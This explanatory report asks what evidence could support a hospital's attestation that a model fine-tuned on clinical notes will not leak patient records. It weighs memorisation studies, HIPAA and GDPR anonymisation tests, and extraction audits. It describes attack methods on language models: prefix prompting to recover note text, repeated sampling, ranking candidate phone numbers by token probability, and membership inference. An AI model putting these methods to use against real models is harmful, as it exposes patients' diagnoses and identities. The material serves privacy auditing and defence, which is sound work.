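# What evidence could support an attestation that a fine-tuned model will not leak patient records

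## What a fine-tuned model can leak and what an attestation would claim

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train the model on a very large general collection of text. Hospitals and software vendors can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. Fine-tuning on clinical notes lets the model learn the abbreviations, note formats and treatment habits that general text lacks. A fine-tuned model can also retain details about individual patients, and someone with access to the model may be able to extract them. A customer, partner or regulator may therefore want an attestation, a signed statement of fact about the model that they can rely on. Many such requests stem from health privacy law,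 chiefly HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe.

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone may copy) and fine-tunes it on 600,000 notes from 50,000 patients, an average of 12 notes each. The hospital wants to share the fine-tuned model with a partner, which first asks it to attest that the model will not leak patient records. Every later section uses this example.

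### How fine-tuning works

What a model does depends on its weights, billions of numbers arranged in large grids called matrices. During training, software feeds the model a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal of full fine-tuning as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

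where Φ stands for all the weights, x for the input, and y for the text the model should produce, token by token. Nothing in this formula separates a sentence about warfarin dosing from a patient's telephone number. Raising the probability of either one counts as progress.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the working matrix becomes $W_0 + BA$. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million values, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than 1% of that number. The owner can add the correction into the original weights and ship one model, or ship B and A separately as a small "adapter" file. Both the merged model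 and the adapter file contain whatever the training retained from the notes.

A rough calculation suggests that an adapter is large enough to hold some patient records. *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, cites a storage limit of about 2 bits per parameter and counts about 3 million LoRA parameters per unit of rank on a model with 8 billion weights. At rank 16, that makes room for some 96 million bits. If the hospital's notes average about 2,600 tokens each, as they do in a large family-medicine collection, the whole set comes to about 1.6 billion tokens. At the company's rule of thumb of 1 bit per token, the adapter could store perhaps 6% of it. Shared among 50,000 patients, though, 96 million bits is still more than 1,900 bits per patient, and a ten-digit telephone number needs about 33. Only long training approaches the storage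 limit, and much of the space will go to general patterns. Even so, the limit rules out very little except wholesale storage of the charts.

### Memorisation and generalisation

A model that completes "type 2 diabetes, started on" with "metformin" has learned something about medicine, while one that completes a patient's name with that patient's telephone number has retained something about one person. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses compression to measure this difference. It compares the number of bits needed to encode a text using a reference model that captures only general patterns with the number needed when the trained model is also available. The paper calls the saving unintended memorisation, and knowledge of the general patterns generalisation. The distinction matters for any audit because a model can produce a string without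 having memorised it, just as it can add two numbers whose sum was not in its training data.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a version that a hospital could run. They split a dataset at random into halves, train one model on each half with the same recipe, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same token. For a token from the first model's half, the score is

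$$\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Both halves teach the common patterns, so those cancel. What is left comes from records that only one of the models saw.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used this score and several older ones to trace when memorisation sets in. They think a model first learns what the examples share and then, if training continues, fits what is peculiar to each. Memorisation kept growing until training had run roughly ten times as long as it took to reach the best performance on held-out text. It was worse with small datasets, high learning rates, and secrets that the model could not work out from the rest of the record. Stopping training when held-out performance was best removed much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise predictable text, such as a medical record number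 in a templated note.

Fine-tuning usually passes over the same data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. In experiments on worked reasoning examples, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect memorisation after 16 epochs, with either 200 or 3,200 examples. Clinical data also contains repetition within each epoch. If a patient's name heads each of 12 notes and the hospital trains for three epochs, the model is trained on that name 36 times. Clinicians also repeat diagnoses and histories when they copy old text into new notes.

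How much repetition matters is unsettled. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted contact details at controlled frequencies and found that the number of repetitions needed for recovery varied widely between models. But on real German discharge summaries, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in which names leaked. The two results are compatible. Many of the most frequent items in the German records were in document headers irrelevant to the task, and context probably mattered more there than frequency. A hospital can expect repetition to raise the risk, but it cannot treat a detail as safe because it appears only once or twice.

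A review of healthcare models by Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, points to attacks that worked well on small fine-tuned models, while similar attacks barely beat guessing on large pretrained ones. Stout (2026) is more sceptical of the risk. *LLMs Are Not Databases* argues that models hold statistical patterns and no retrievable records, and that verbatim memorisation is rare, citing a well-known attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which researchers confirmed 604 cases in more than 600,000 outputs. That is a fair description of general-purpose models trained on enormous web collections, but it applies poorly to models fine-tuned on a small, specialised dataset.

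### Text, facts and membership

The plainest leak is reproduced text. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies an existing definition of extractability to health records. A string is extractable if the model, prompted with the tokens that preceded it in the training data, reproduces it exactly while always choosing the most probable next token. This test is easy to automate, but it can overstate or understate leakage. Clinical notes are full of stock phrases about normal findings. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni et al., 2026) reports that over a third of the text its model had copied from patients' notes was template text.

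A model can also disclose a fact about a patient without copying a sentence. It might say that someone takes antiretroviral drugs, which suggests HIV, even if the chart never uses those words. Even Stout accepts that verbatim reproduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy harm. Leaked facts are harder to count than copied strings because a correct answer may be a guess. Any competent model told that a patient is a 70-year-old woman will name some common conditions and will often be right. To account for this, Ronaghi and colleagues run the same prompts for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, and count only the extra accuracy on the training patients as leakage.

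The third thing a model can leak is membership, meaning whether a given person's data was in the training set. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists membership inference as a privacy attack separate from training data extraction and from attribute inference, its term for working out a sensitive attribute of a training record. For the example hospital, membership reveals that someone was a patient there, which may or may not be harmless. For a model trained only on an HIV clinic's notes, membership would come close to revealing the diagnosis.

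A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Noor and colleagues found that scores that separated training examples from unseen ones did not reliably identify the details an attacker could extract. If an attestation mentions only "leaks", the reader has to guess which kind the hospital looked for.

### The attacker's access and knowledge

Some attackers can only type prompts and read the replies, which the operator can restrict with filters, refusals and query limits. Others can also see token probabilities, which many APIs return, so they don't need the model to write anything revealing. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "HIV positive" and "HIV negative" after a patient's name, or rank a thousand candidate telephone numbers by probability.

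An attacker with the full weights can do all of this without limit or supervision, and can remove any refusal behaviour the hospital trained into the model. NIST calls an attack black-box if the attacker has minimal knowledge of the system, white-box if the attacker has full knowledge, including of the training data, and grey-box if it falls in between. An attack by the hospital's partner would be grey-box, since the partner would have the weights but presumably not the notes. Because the original model is public, the partner could also compare the two versions and see exactly how fine-tuning changed the weights. If the hospital sends a LoRA adapter, the file consists of those changes.

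What the attacker already knows about the patient matters at least as much. Ronaghi and colleagues built their evaluation around plausible levels of prior knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | A casual acquaintance, or anyone reading public records and social media |
| The same, with the patient's name | The same people |
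| The same, with part of the medication list | A pharmacist, home caregiver or relative |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice location | Billing staff, someone in the household, anyone holding an appointment reminder |
| The appointment details, with the opening parts of the latest note | Someone holding a leaked fragment of the chart |

They tested the same model at every level, and the share of generated text that copied the patient's notes ranged from 4.8% at the lowest level to 85.6% at the highest. A hospital that tested only the lowest level could truthfully report very little copying.

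Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues argue in *KART* (2021) that a leak is well defined only once four things are fixed: the attacker's knowledge of the target, the anonymisation applied to the training data, any other resources the attacker holds, and the information the attacker is after. A model that reveals only that "diabetes" appeared somewhere in its training notes harms nobody, but if it links the word to a patient whose name the attacker knows, the attacker learns a diagnosis. Other resources can be just as damaging. If a hospital has published a de-identified version of the same notes, an attacker could use a model trained on the originals to restore the missing names.

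Studies of LoRA disagree about leakage partly because they assume attackers with different prior knowledge. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that LoRA brings memorisation close to zero, and describes it as a potential way to preserve privacy. Wang and Li tested an attacker with no prior knowledge by starting each model from an empty prompt, drawing 1,000 samples and looking for overlap with the training set. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, but gave the attacker the text leading up to an email address or telephone number, and recovered at least half of the most-repeated values from three of their four models. The studies also used different datasets and tasks, which may explain some of the difference. A vendor and a critic could each cite one of these studies accurately and reach opposite conclusions about whether LoRA is safe.

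The claim "the model will not leak patient records" therefore has no fixed meaning. A meaningful claim would specify what access a person has to the model, what they already know and what kind of leak is ruled out. An example would be that a person who has the weights and knows a patient's name, date of birth and last appointment cannot use the model to learn that patient's diagnoses.

### What the signature would cover

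Even that sentence could rest on very different kinds of evidence. The hospital might be reporting that, on a certain date, a named team tried certain prompts for a certain number of patients and recovered nothing. Anyone with the logs can check such a claim, but it covers only those attacks on that version of the model. NIST cautions that most defences in this field are empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and that new attacks may defeat them.

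A claim about how the hospital trained the model can also be checked against code and training records. Its value depends on the evidence that the training method limits leakage. For early stopping or LoRA, that evidence is experience with other models and other data, while for differential privacy it is a theorem. Nakamura and colleagues note that the theorem holds whatever the attacker already knows, though it limits the risk without removing it.

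The partner is asking the hospital to attest that the model "will not leak" patient records. That claim covers every future prompt, including ones nobody has yet invented, and a single counterexample makes it false. The hospital can have only test results and training records to support it, and no finite set of tests can establish it. Sharing the weights makes the claim harder to support, because the hospital cannot recall them when someone publishes a better attack, and the partner may fine-tune the model in ways the hospital never tested.

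Those files might contain five kinds of evidence. In an extraction audit, testers prompt the model as an attacker would and count how often it outputs training text or patient facts. A membership test checks whether the model's outputs can be used to distinguish patients in the training data from comparable patients outside it. In a canary test, the developer plants invented records containing random strings before training, then tries to recover them from the model. Recovering a string demonstrates memorisation because nobody could guess it. A differential privacy guarantee is a mathematical limit, stated as two numbers, epsilon and delta, on how much one unit of data, such as a note or a patient's whole chart, can change the result of training. An unlearning claim is that the developer has altered a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain records.

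## What health privacy law requires to be shown

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR requires a hospital to attest that a model will not leak patient records. Under both laws, a hospital needs a legal basis to share information about identifiable patients, and the recipient usually takes on duties too. Most of these restrictions don't apply if the information no longer counts as identifiable. The hospital's lawyers would therefore first ask whether the model's weights are still patient data, and what evidence would show that they are not.

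### De-identification under HIPAA

HIPAA's Privacy Rule binds "covered entities": health plans, most healthcare providers, and the clearinghouses that process their claims. It also binds their business associates, the outside firms that handle patient information for them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. Its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes protected health information (PHI) as information that relates to someone's health, care or payment for care, and that either identifies that person or could reasonably be used to do so. A telephone directory is not PHI because it contains no health information. A report that gives only the average age of a health plan's members is not PHI either, because it identifies none of them.

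Information stops being PHI once a covered entity de-identifies it. The standard, 45 CFR 164.514, offers two ways to do this (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*).

On the first route, known as Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for patients and their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, street addresses, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, any date more precise than a year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from what is left.

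Safe Harbor works best for data in labelled fields. HHS also applies it to free text, but warns that a doctor's account of a patient's history or lifestyle may identify the patient without any listed identifier. Safe Harbor is even less suited to model weights, because a telephone number inside a model may exist only as a tendency to produce certain digits after a certain name, which leaves the hospital nothing to find and delete. HHS requires the removal of an identifier from free text if it is recognisable as one. Nobody can recognise a telephone number in a matrix of weights, but a vendor cannot use this to justify leaving the number in the model once it knows that somebody can extract it.

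The "actual knowledge" condition also gives hospitals an incentive not to test their models. HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, and says that having read studies about re-identification is not enough by itself. A hospital that never tests its model can therefore deny actual knowledge more easily than one that runs an extraction audit and finds a single leak.

The second route, expert determination, suits a model better. Someone with experience in statistical methods of de-identification must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the information alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. HHS requires no particular degree or method, though it may review the expert's experience and ask for this documentation. This is the closest thing in current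 US health privacy law to the attestation the partner wants, because a named person gives reasons for a conclusion about a particular recipient.

HHS sets no number for "very small", but its examples give some sense of scale. It rates birth year, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code as low risk for distinguishing people, because an estimated 0.04% of US residents have a unique combination of them. More than half have a unique combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. If the hospital's 50,000 patients resembled the country, 0.04% would be about 20 people. To identify them, someone would still need a source that lists names with those traits, such as a voter register, and a way to match it to the patient records.

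A model trained on notes that contain names removes much of that difficulty, because the attacker can start with a name and ask for the diagnosis. The expert would have to estimate how often this works for a partner that has the weights and any other information it can reasonably obtain. HHS cautions that a risk judged acceptable in one environment may be unacceptable in another, so a determination written for one research partner would cover only that partner and would not support publishing the weights online.

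Some experts also put an end date on their determinations because technology and outside data change. HHS says data already released does not automatically lose its de-identified status on that date, but an expert should review the data again before further releases. This works well enough for monthly data deliveries, but a hospital hands over a model's weights all at once, so there is no later release to review.

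HHS issued this guidance in November 2012, years before hospitals began fine-tuning large language models. HHS states that its guidance documents generally lack the force of law.

### Whether model weights are PHI

The de-identification standard does not mention AI models. In the preamble to a proposed revision of HIPAA's Security Rule in January 2025, HHS treated PHI in training data and prediction models as protected. This implies that a model can contain PHI, but does not establish how to tell whether a particular model does.

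A vendor could argue that a fine-tuned model's weights are not PHI by comparing them to the average age of a health plan's members. The plan calculates that average from individual members' records, but it is not PHI because nobody can identify a member from it. On this view, the weights are also a statistic calculated from many people's records, though a much more complex one.

The comparison holds only if nobody can recover patient information from the weights either. HIPAA protects identifiable health information "in any form or medium", so it doesn't matter that a person cannot read the weights directly. A compressed patient chart is still a patient chart, even though nobody can read the compressed file directly. HHS's treatment of codes derived from patient information also depends on whether the recipient can recover the patient's identity. It counts a code as an identifier under Safe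 Harbor if the recipient could reverse the method that produced it, but lets an expert approve codes whose secret key stays private.

If the same reasoning applies to models, whether the weights are PHI depends on what a recipient could learn from them about identifiable patients. This seems the most sensible reading, but it makes a model's legal status unstable. Two models fine-tuned on the same notes could differ in status because one was trained for ten more epochs, and a model could become PHI when someone publishes a better attack.

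A model could leak PHI without reproducing text verbatim. HHS's examples of PHI include the fact that a named person received treatment at a certain clinic. A successful membership inference attack on the hospital's model reveals nearly the same fact about a patient.

### Training on notes that are already de-identified

The hospital could avoid much of this uncertainty by de-identifying the 600,000 notes before fine-tuning. The Privacy Rule does not restrict how a hospital uses or shares properly de-identified information, and there is a strong argument that the same applies to a model trained only on such notes. The model may still memorise notes, but any note an attacker extracted would not include the patient's name.

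The claim depends on how thoroughly the hospital removed identifiers from the notes. Identifiers in clinical text often lack labels, and HHS gives the example of "5/97", which might be a date or a ratio. If the software misses a name, the hospital will train the model on a name it believes it removed, and the model may reproduce it along with the surrounding note.

Patients can also be identifiable from notes that the hospital has cleaned correctly. Researchers at NYU Langone Health reported in 2026 that they could re-identify some patients from notes without the Safe Harbor identifiers. They used a language model to infer traits such as sex and neighbourhood from the remaining text, which narrowed down who the patient might be. That finding weakens the case for relying on Safe Harbor for narrative text. Under HHS's guidance, however, knowing of the study does not by itself give a hospital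 actual knowledge that its own notes could identify patients. An expert determination that ignored the study would be harder to defend, since the expert has to consider what a recipient could do with reasonably available information.

An expert determination for the notes does not automatically extend to the model. The expert may have assumed that the notes would stay on a secure research server, but the partner will run the model on its own machines. HHS also tells experts who approve several versions of a dataset to make sure that nobody can combine them to identify patients. Publishing de-identified notes and also sharing a model trained on the originals raises the same concern, as Nakamura and colleagues warned.

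HIPAA also has an intermediate category, the limited data set. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. The result is still PHI, and the hospital may share it only for research, public health or healthcare operations. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. If the hospital trained a model on a limited data set, it might share the model on similar terms. It would then rely on the recipient's promise as well as on any evidence about the model.

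### Vendors and breaches

Many hospitals will hire a vendor to do the fine-tuning. The vendor is then a business associate, and HIPAA requires a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the notes. The vendor must safeguard PHI, report any use or disclosure that the contract does not allow, and bind its own subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible.

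Because of these duties, whether the weights are PHI affects what the vendor can sell. Suppose the vendor wants to offer the hospital's fine-tuned model to a second hospital. If the weights are PHI, the vendor would be disclosing the first hospital's patient information, and it may have to destroy the model when the contract ends. If the vendor says the model is de-identified, it needs both evidence and permission. HHS states that a business associate may de-identify PHI for a covered entity only as far as their agreement authorises, so even excellent test results would not be enough without that authorisation.

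HIPAA's breach rule, 45 CFR 164.402, applies after something has gone wrong. If someone acquires, uses or discloses PHI in a way the Privacy Rule does not permit, the law presumes a breach, and the hospital must notify the affected patients. It can rebut the presumption by demonstrating a "low probability" that the PHI has been compromised. The assessment must cover at least four factors:

- the kind of information involved, including how easily someone could re-identify the patients
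- who received or used it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk since

Suppose the hospital sends the weights to the partner, believing they are not PHI, and a researcher later shows that they reveal diagnoses. Earlier audit results would help with the first factor, the nature and extent of the information involved. A partner with its own HIPAA duties would help with the second, who received the information. The third, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, would be difficult to assess. If the partner had used the model through the hospital's servers, the hospital could search its logs for prompts that named patients, but it has no logs of what the partner did with a copy of the weights.

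### Recent and pending changes in the United States

HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The amendments are meant to improve patients' access to their own records and make it easier to share information for coordinated care. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) explains that the main deadline for giving patients their records falls from 30 days to 15, and that covered entities have 180 days after the effective date to comply. None of this appears to change the test for de-identification. Hospitals get extra time to revise qualifying business associate agreements. That would be a good time to settle whether vendors may train models on patient notes and what happens to those models afterwards.

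The Security Rule proposed in January 2025 would come closer to requiring an attestation. A business associate would have to verify in writing, at least once a year, that it had the required technical safeguards in place. An expert would analyse its systems, and someone would certify that the analysis was accurate. But these safeguards are measures such as encryption and access controls, and a vendor could truthfully certify every one of them while its model reproduced patient notes for authorised users. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that HHS has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals.

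The Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S.3097) would extend privacy protections to health data that HIPAA does not cover, such as data from wearable devices. A Senate committee reported the bill in August 2026, but it is not law.

### Whether a model is personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the data's holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. If the notes are personal data, training on them falls under the GDPR even if the finished model turns out to be anonymous. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for the training and, because health data receives special protection, one of a short list of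 exemptions as well.

European authorities have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, so it contains no record of any person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people cannot demand access to or erasure of their data in the model itself. The GDPR would still apply to training, and to personal data in a system's inputs and outputs.

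Two months later the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for a common position. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The board writes that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form that differs from the original but still carries its information. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. A model is not anonymous if someone can obtain personal data about the people in its training set by means reasonably likely to be used.

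The EDPB's argument is stronger. Hamburg's description of tokens is accurate, but it also fits a model that completes a patient's name with that patient's telephone number. Hamburg's position has practical appeal, since regulators would not have to investigate every model's contents, and many models may reveal nothing about anyone in their training data. The EDPB's approach also allows for those models, because it leaves national authorities to decide case by case and expects them to take its opinion into account.

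The EDPB does not consider a model anonymous if its developer designed it to supply personal data from its training set when asked about a particular person. A model that a hospital fine-tuned to answer doctors' questions about named patients from its training data would therefore not count as anonymous. The example hospital wants its model to learn how clinicians write and treat patients, so the hospital can at least try to show that the model is anonymous.

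To succeed, the attestation must show that two likelihoods are "insignificant" for any data subject, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The first is that somebody extracts personal data about patients in the training data directly from the model. The second is that somebody obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. If a nurse asks an ordinary question and receives another patient's history, that counts as much as a disclosure to a determined attacker.

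The EDPB wants the assessment to cover direct access to the model as well, so controls on the hospital's own interface are not enough. The board accepts that a public model, open to unknown people using unknown methods, may need a different level of testing from one that only employees can reach. The hospital's partner falls between these cases, but the hospital must still consider unintended recipients, including people who might obtain the model through a leak at the partner. The EDPB lists the kinds of evidence that authorities may weigh, from training choices to attack tests, but does not treat any of them as conclusive.

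If the hospital fails to show that the model is anonymous, the model may still be lawful, but the hospital and the partner would have to treat the weights as personal data and justify what they do with them. If the partner decides for itself how to use the model, it would also be expected to check that the hospital developed it lawfully.

### The same model in different hands

In 2025 the EU's highest court decided *EDPS v SRB*. The case concerned an EU agency that handles failing banks, which had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to a consultancy. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) draw on the judgment for the principle that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can do with it. This principle matters to anyone sharing a model. The EDPB adopted the guidelines in July 2026 as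 a draft for public consultation, so the text may change.

If the partner uses the model independently, the test is whether the partner could identify patients. The EDPB gives the similar example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the partner only works on the hospital's behalf, the test for both of them is whether the hospital could identify patients, which is far easier if it still holds the original charts.

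The court held that the agency should have told people who would receive their comments, whether or not the consultancy could identify anyone, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that failed to inform patients when it collected their data cannot excuse the failure on the grounds that its partner is unable to identify them. If the partner is reasonably likely to pass the weights to a recipient that may have realistic means of identifying patients, the EDPB treats the data as personal for that transfer and indirectly for the partner too.

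A partner's contractual promise not to attack the model can support technical measures but cannot replace them. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey laws against re-identification unless evidence suggests otherwise, but it does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. It also warns against arguing that nobody would have a motive to identify the patients, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

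### The No Inference criterion

The draft guidelines contain three technical tests: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data passes the first if it contains no unique combination of attributes belonging to one person, and the second if nobody can match its records to the same person's records elsewhere. Data that passes all three can safely count as anonymous. No Inference is the most relevant to language models, because a model has no rows to isolate, but users can still prompt it for information about people.

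To meet the No Inference criterion, the data must not support any inference that is both specific and meaningful. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data under test rather than on general knowledge or facts about the wider population. If the hospital's model predicts that a new patient with certain symptoms has diabetes, the prediction is personal data about that patient, but it does not make the model personal data, because the patient was never in the training set and the model is applying a general pattern.

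For a patient who was in the training set, it is harder to tell whether an inference comes from the patient's own record or from the wider population. Ideally, the EDPB would have the assessor trace how the model made the inference, but this is rarely possible in a large language model. The alternative is to compare two models. The first is the fine-tuned model $A(D)$, where $D$ is the hospital's notes and $A$ is the training process. The second is $A(D')$, trained in the same way on $D'$, a copy of the notes with everything about the patient removed. An inference about the patient that works equally well with both models comes from the wider population, while one that works only with $A(D)$ relies on the patient's own record.

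If both models give a 30% probability that a named 70-year-old has hypertension, the hospital has leaked nothing, even if the patient does have it. But if the first model gives a 60% probability that the patient has HIV and the second gives less than 1%, the extra information almost certainly came from the notes. Ronaghi and colleagues' comparison with similar patients approximates this test, and differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on the same kind of difference.

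The comparison gives "leak" a clear meaning, but it requires a lot of computation. Covering every patient would take 50,000 further training runs. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on identical notes will differ slightly, and the hospital would need repeated runs to tell a small leak from ordinary variation. It could greatly reduce the computation by training on random halves of the patients, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did, but each comparison would then reflect the removal of thousands of people instead of one. The partner could not run the test because it does not have the notes.

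Data can also fail the criterion by revealing membership. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset from which someone can work out that a person belonged to a rowing club. Membership of a hospital's training set is likely to be more sensitive. The board also mentions prompting an AI model with known facts about a person to learn something new.

A correct answer may not count against the hospital if the attacker cannot tell which answer is correct. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers salaries from a company's data and gets one employee's right with significant confidence, but can only guess which one. The technique fails because nobody could act on the result. A model that produced one real telephone number among a thousand false ones might pass the No Inference test for the same reason, but not if the attacker could use token probabilities to pick out the real one. Even if the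 model fails the test, the EDPB calls for further analysis before concluding that it is personal data.

### How the thresholds compare

| Test | Status | What the hospital must show | Whose abilities or knowledge count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | In force | 18 identifiers removed, no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient | The hospital's own knowledge |
| HIPAA expert determination | In force | "Very small" risk of identification | An anticipated recipient |
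| HIPAA breach rule | In force | "Low probability" that PHI was compromised | Whoever received or used the PHI |
| GDPR, as read in Opinion 28/2024 | Law in force; opinion adopted in 2024 | "Insignificant" likelihood of extraction or disclosure, for any data subject | The controller and others, including unintended recipients |
| No Inference criterion | Draft | No specific and meaningful inference about a person | Each organisation or person for whom the data should be anonymous |

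None of these tests requires zero risk. HHS says the risk in properly de-identified data "is not zero", and the EDPB says the same of anonymous data. None of the tests sets a numerical limit on risk for models, so a hospital has no published acceptable extraction rate to compare its audit result with.

HIPAA and the European test also differ in how they treat a small number of badly exposed patients. Suppose testing shows that the partner could reliably learn the diagnoses of five patients whose names it knows, or 0.01% of the total, and nothing about the other 49,995. An expert working under HIPAA might call the overall risk very small, though HHS says that experts also try to find the most vulnerable record, and an expert who did so here would hesitate. The European test is stricter because the EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, unless the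 hospital can handle the exposed records separately. The hospital cannot withhold five patients' influence when it shares a model's weights, so those five would probably make the whole model personal data.

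## Extraction audits on real records

An extraction audit is the most direct evidence the hospital could offer, and it produces a leak rate that an expert or regulator can examine. But that rate depends heavily on how the testers set up the attack, and dozens of patients can still be exposed even when an audit finds nothing.

### The steps of an audit

The testers choose some patients from the training data at random, say 3,000 of the hospital's 50,000. They split each of those patients' notes in two, give the model the first part (the prefix) and let it continue. An exact match between its continuation and the rest of the real note (the suffix) counts as extraction. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) used 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, for each part. To test for identifiers, the testers can end the prefix just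 before a name or telephone number and see whether the model supplies the right one.

Auditors have to check each answer against the real notes, because models readily invent plausible details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address, real or not. The paper therefore counts only addresses that appear in the training data. In one experiment, the researchers prompted an open model called GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with only a blank email header. The model's training data included the Enron emails, a public collection of a failed energy company's correspondence, and on average its replies contained 374 distinct addresses from that collection.

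To account for lucky guesses, the testers repeat the procedure on patients whose notes were not in the training data. If the model completes 2% of suffixes for training patients and 1.5% for unseen patients, only the extra 0.5 percentage points are evidence of memorisation. The hospital has to set these unseen patients aside before training. It should hold back all of each patient's notes, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next, and a model trained on eleven of a patient's notes has already been trained on much of the text in the twelfth.

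### Repeated attempts

Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, gives the same answer every time, so one attempt per prefix is enough. But most people use models with some randomness, and they can ask more than once. Hayes and colleagues show how greedy decoding can miss a leak. In one of their examples, the model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix correctly but ranked the true next token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and the output diverged from the original. With random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

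If the model produces a suffix with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has probability $p = 0.001$ of extracting a record, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95%. Hayes and colleagues propose a probabilistic definition that counts a record as extractable within $n$ attempts if this chance reaches a threshold the auditor chooses.

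The measured extraction rate depends heavily on how extraction is defined. On 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from a model with 2.8 billion weights, while the highest rate under repeated sampling was 9.04%. For a 12-billion-weight model from the same family, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. A model might produce almost any text given enough attempts, so the researchers also tested emails the models had not seen. With 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection and differed in style from the Enron ones, so unseen Enron emails would have made a stricter check. Still, repeated guessing is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

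The testers can measure this without generating thousands of continuations. A single pass over a note gives the probability of each token, and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens gives the probability of the whole suffix. Running all 600,000 notes through the model once would take less computing than one more epoch of fine-tuning, so the hospital has little reason to test only a sample of them for verbatim leaks.

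Because the partner will have the weights, the audit should allow for an unlimited number of attempts. Even details that the model rarely produces can matter if an attacker can verify them, since someone with a hundred candidate telephone numbers can call them all. Rare outputs matter less for diagnoses. If a model mentions HIV in one of every thousand replies about a patient, an attacker learns nothing unless it mentions HIV less often for other people.

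### What counts as a leak

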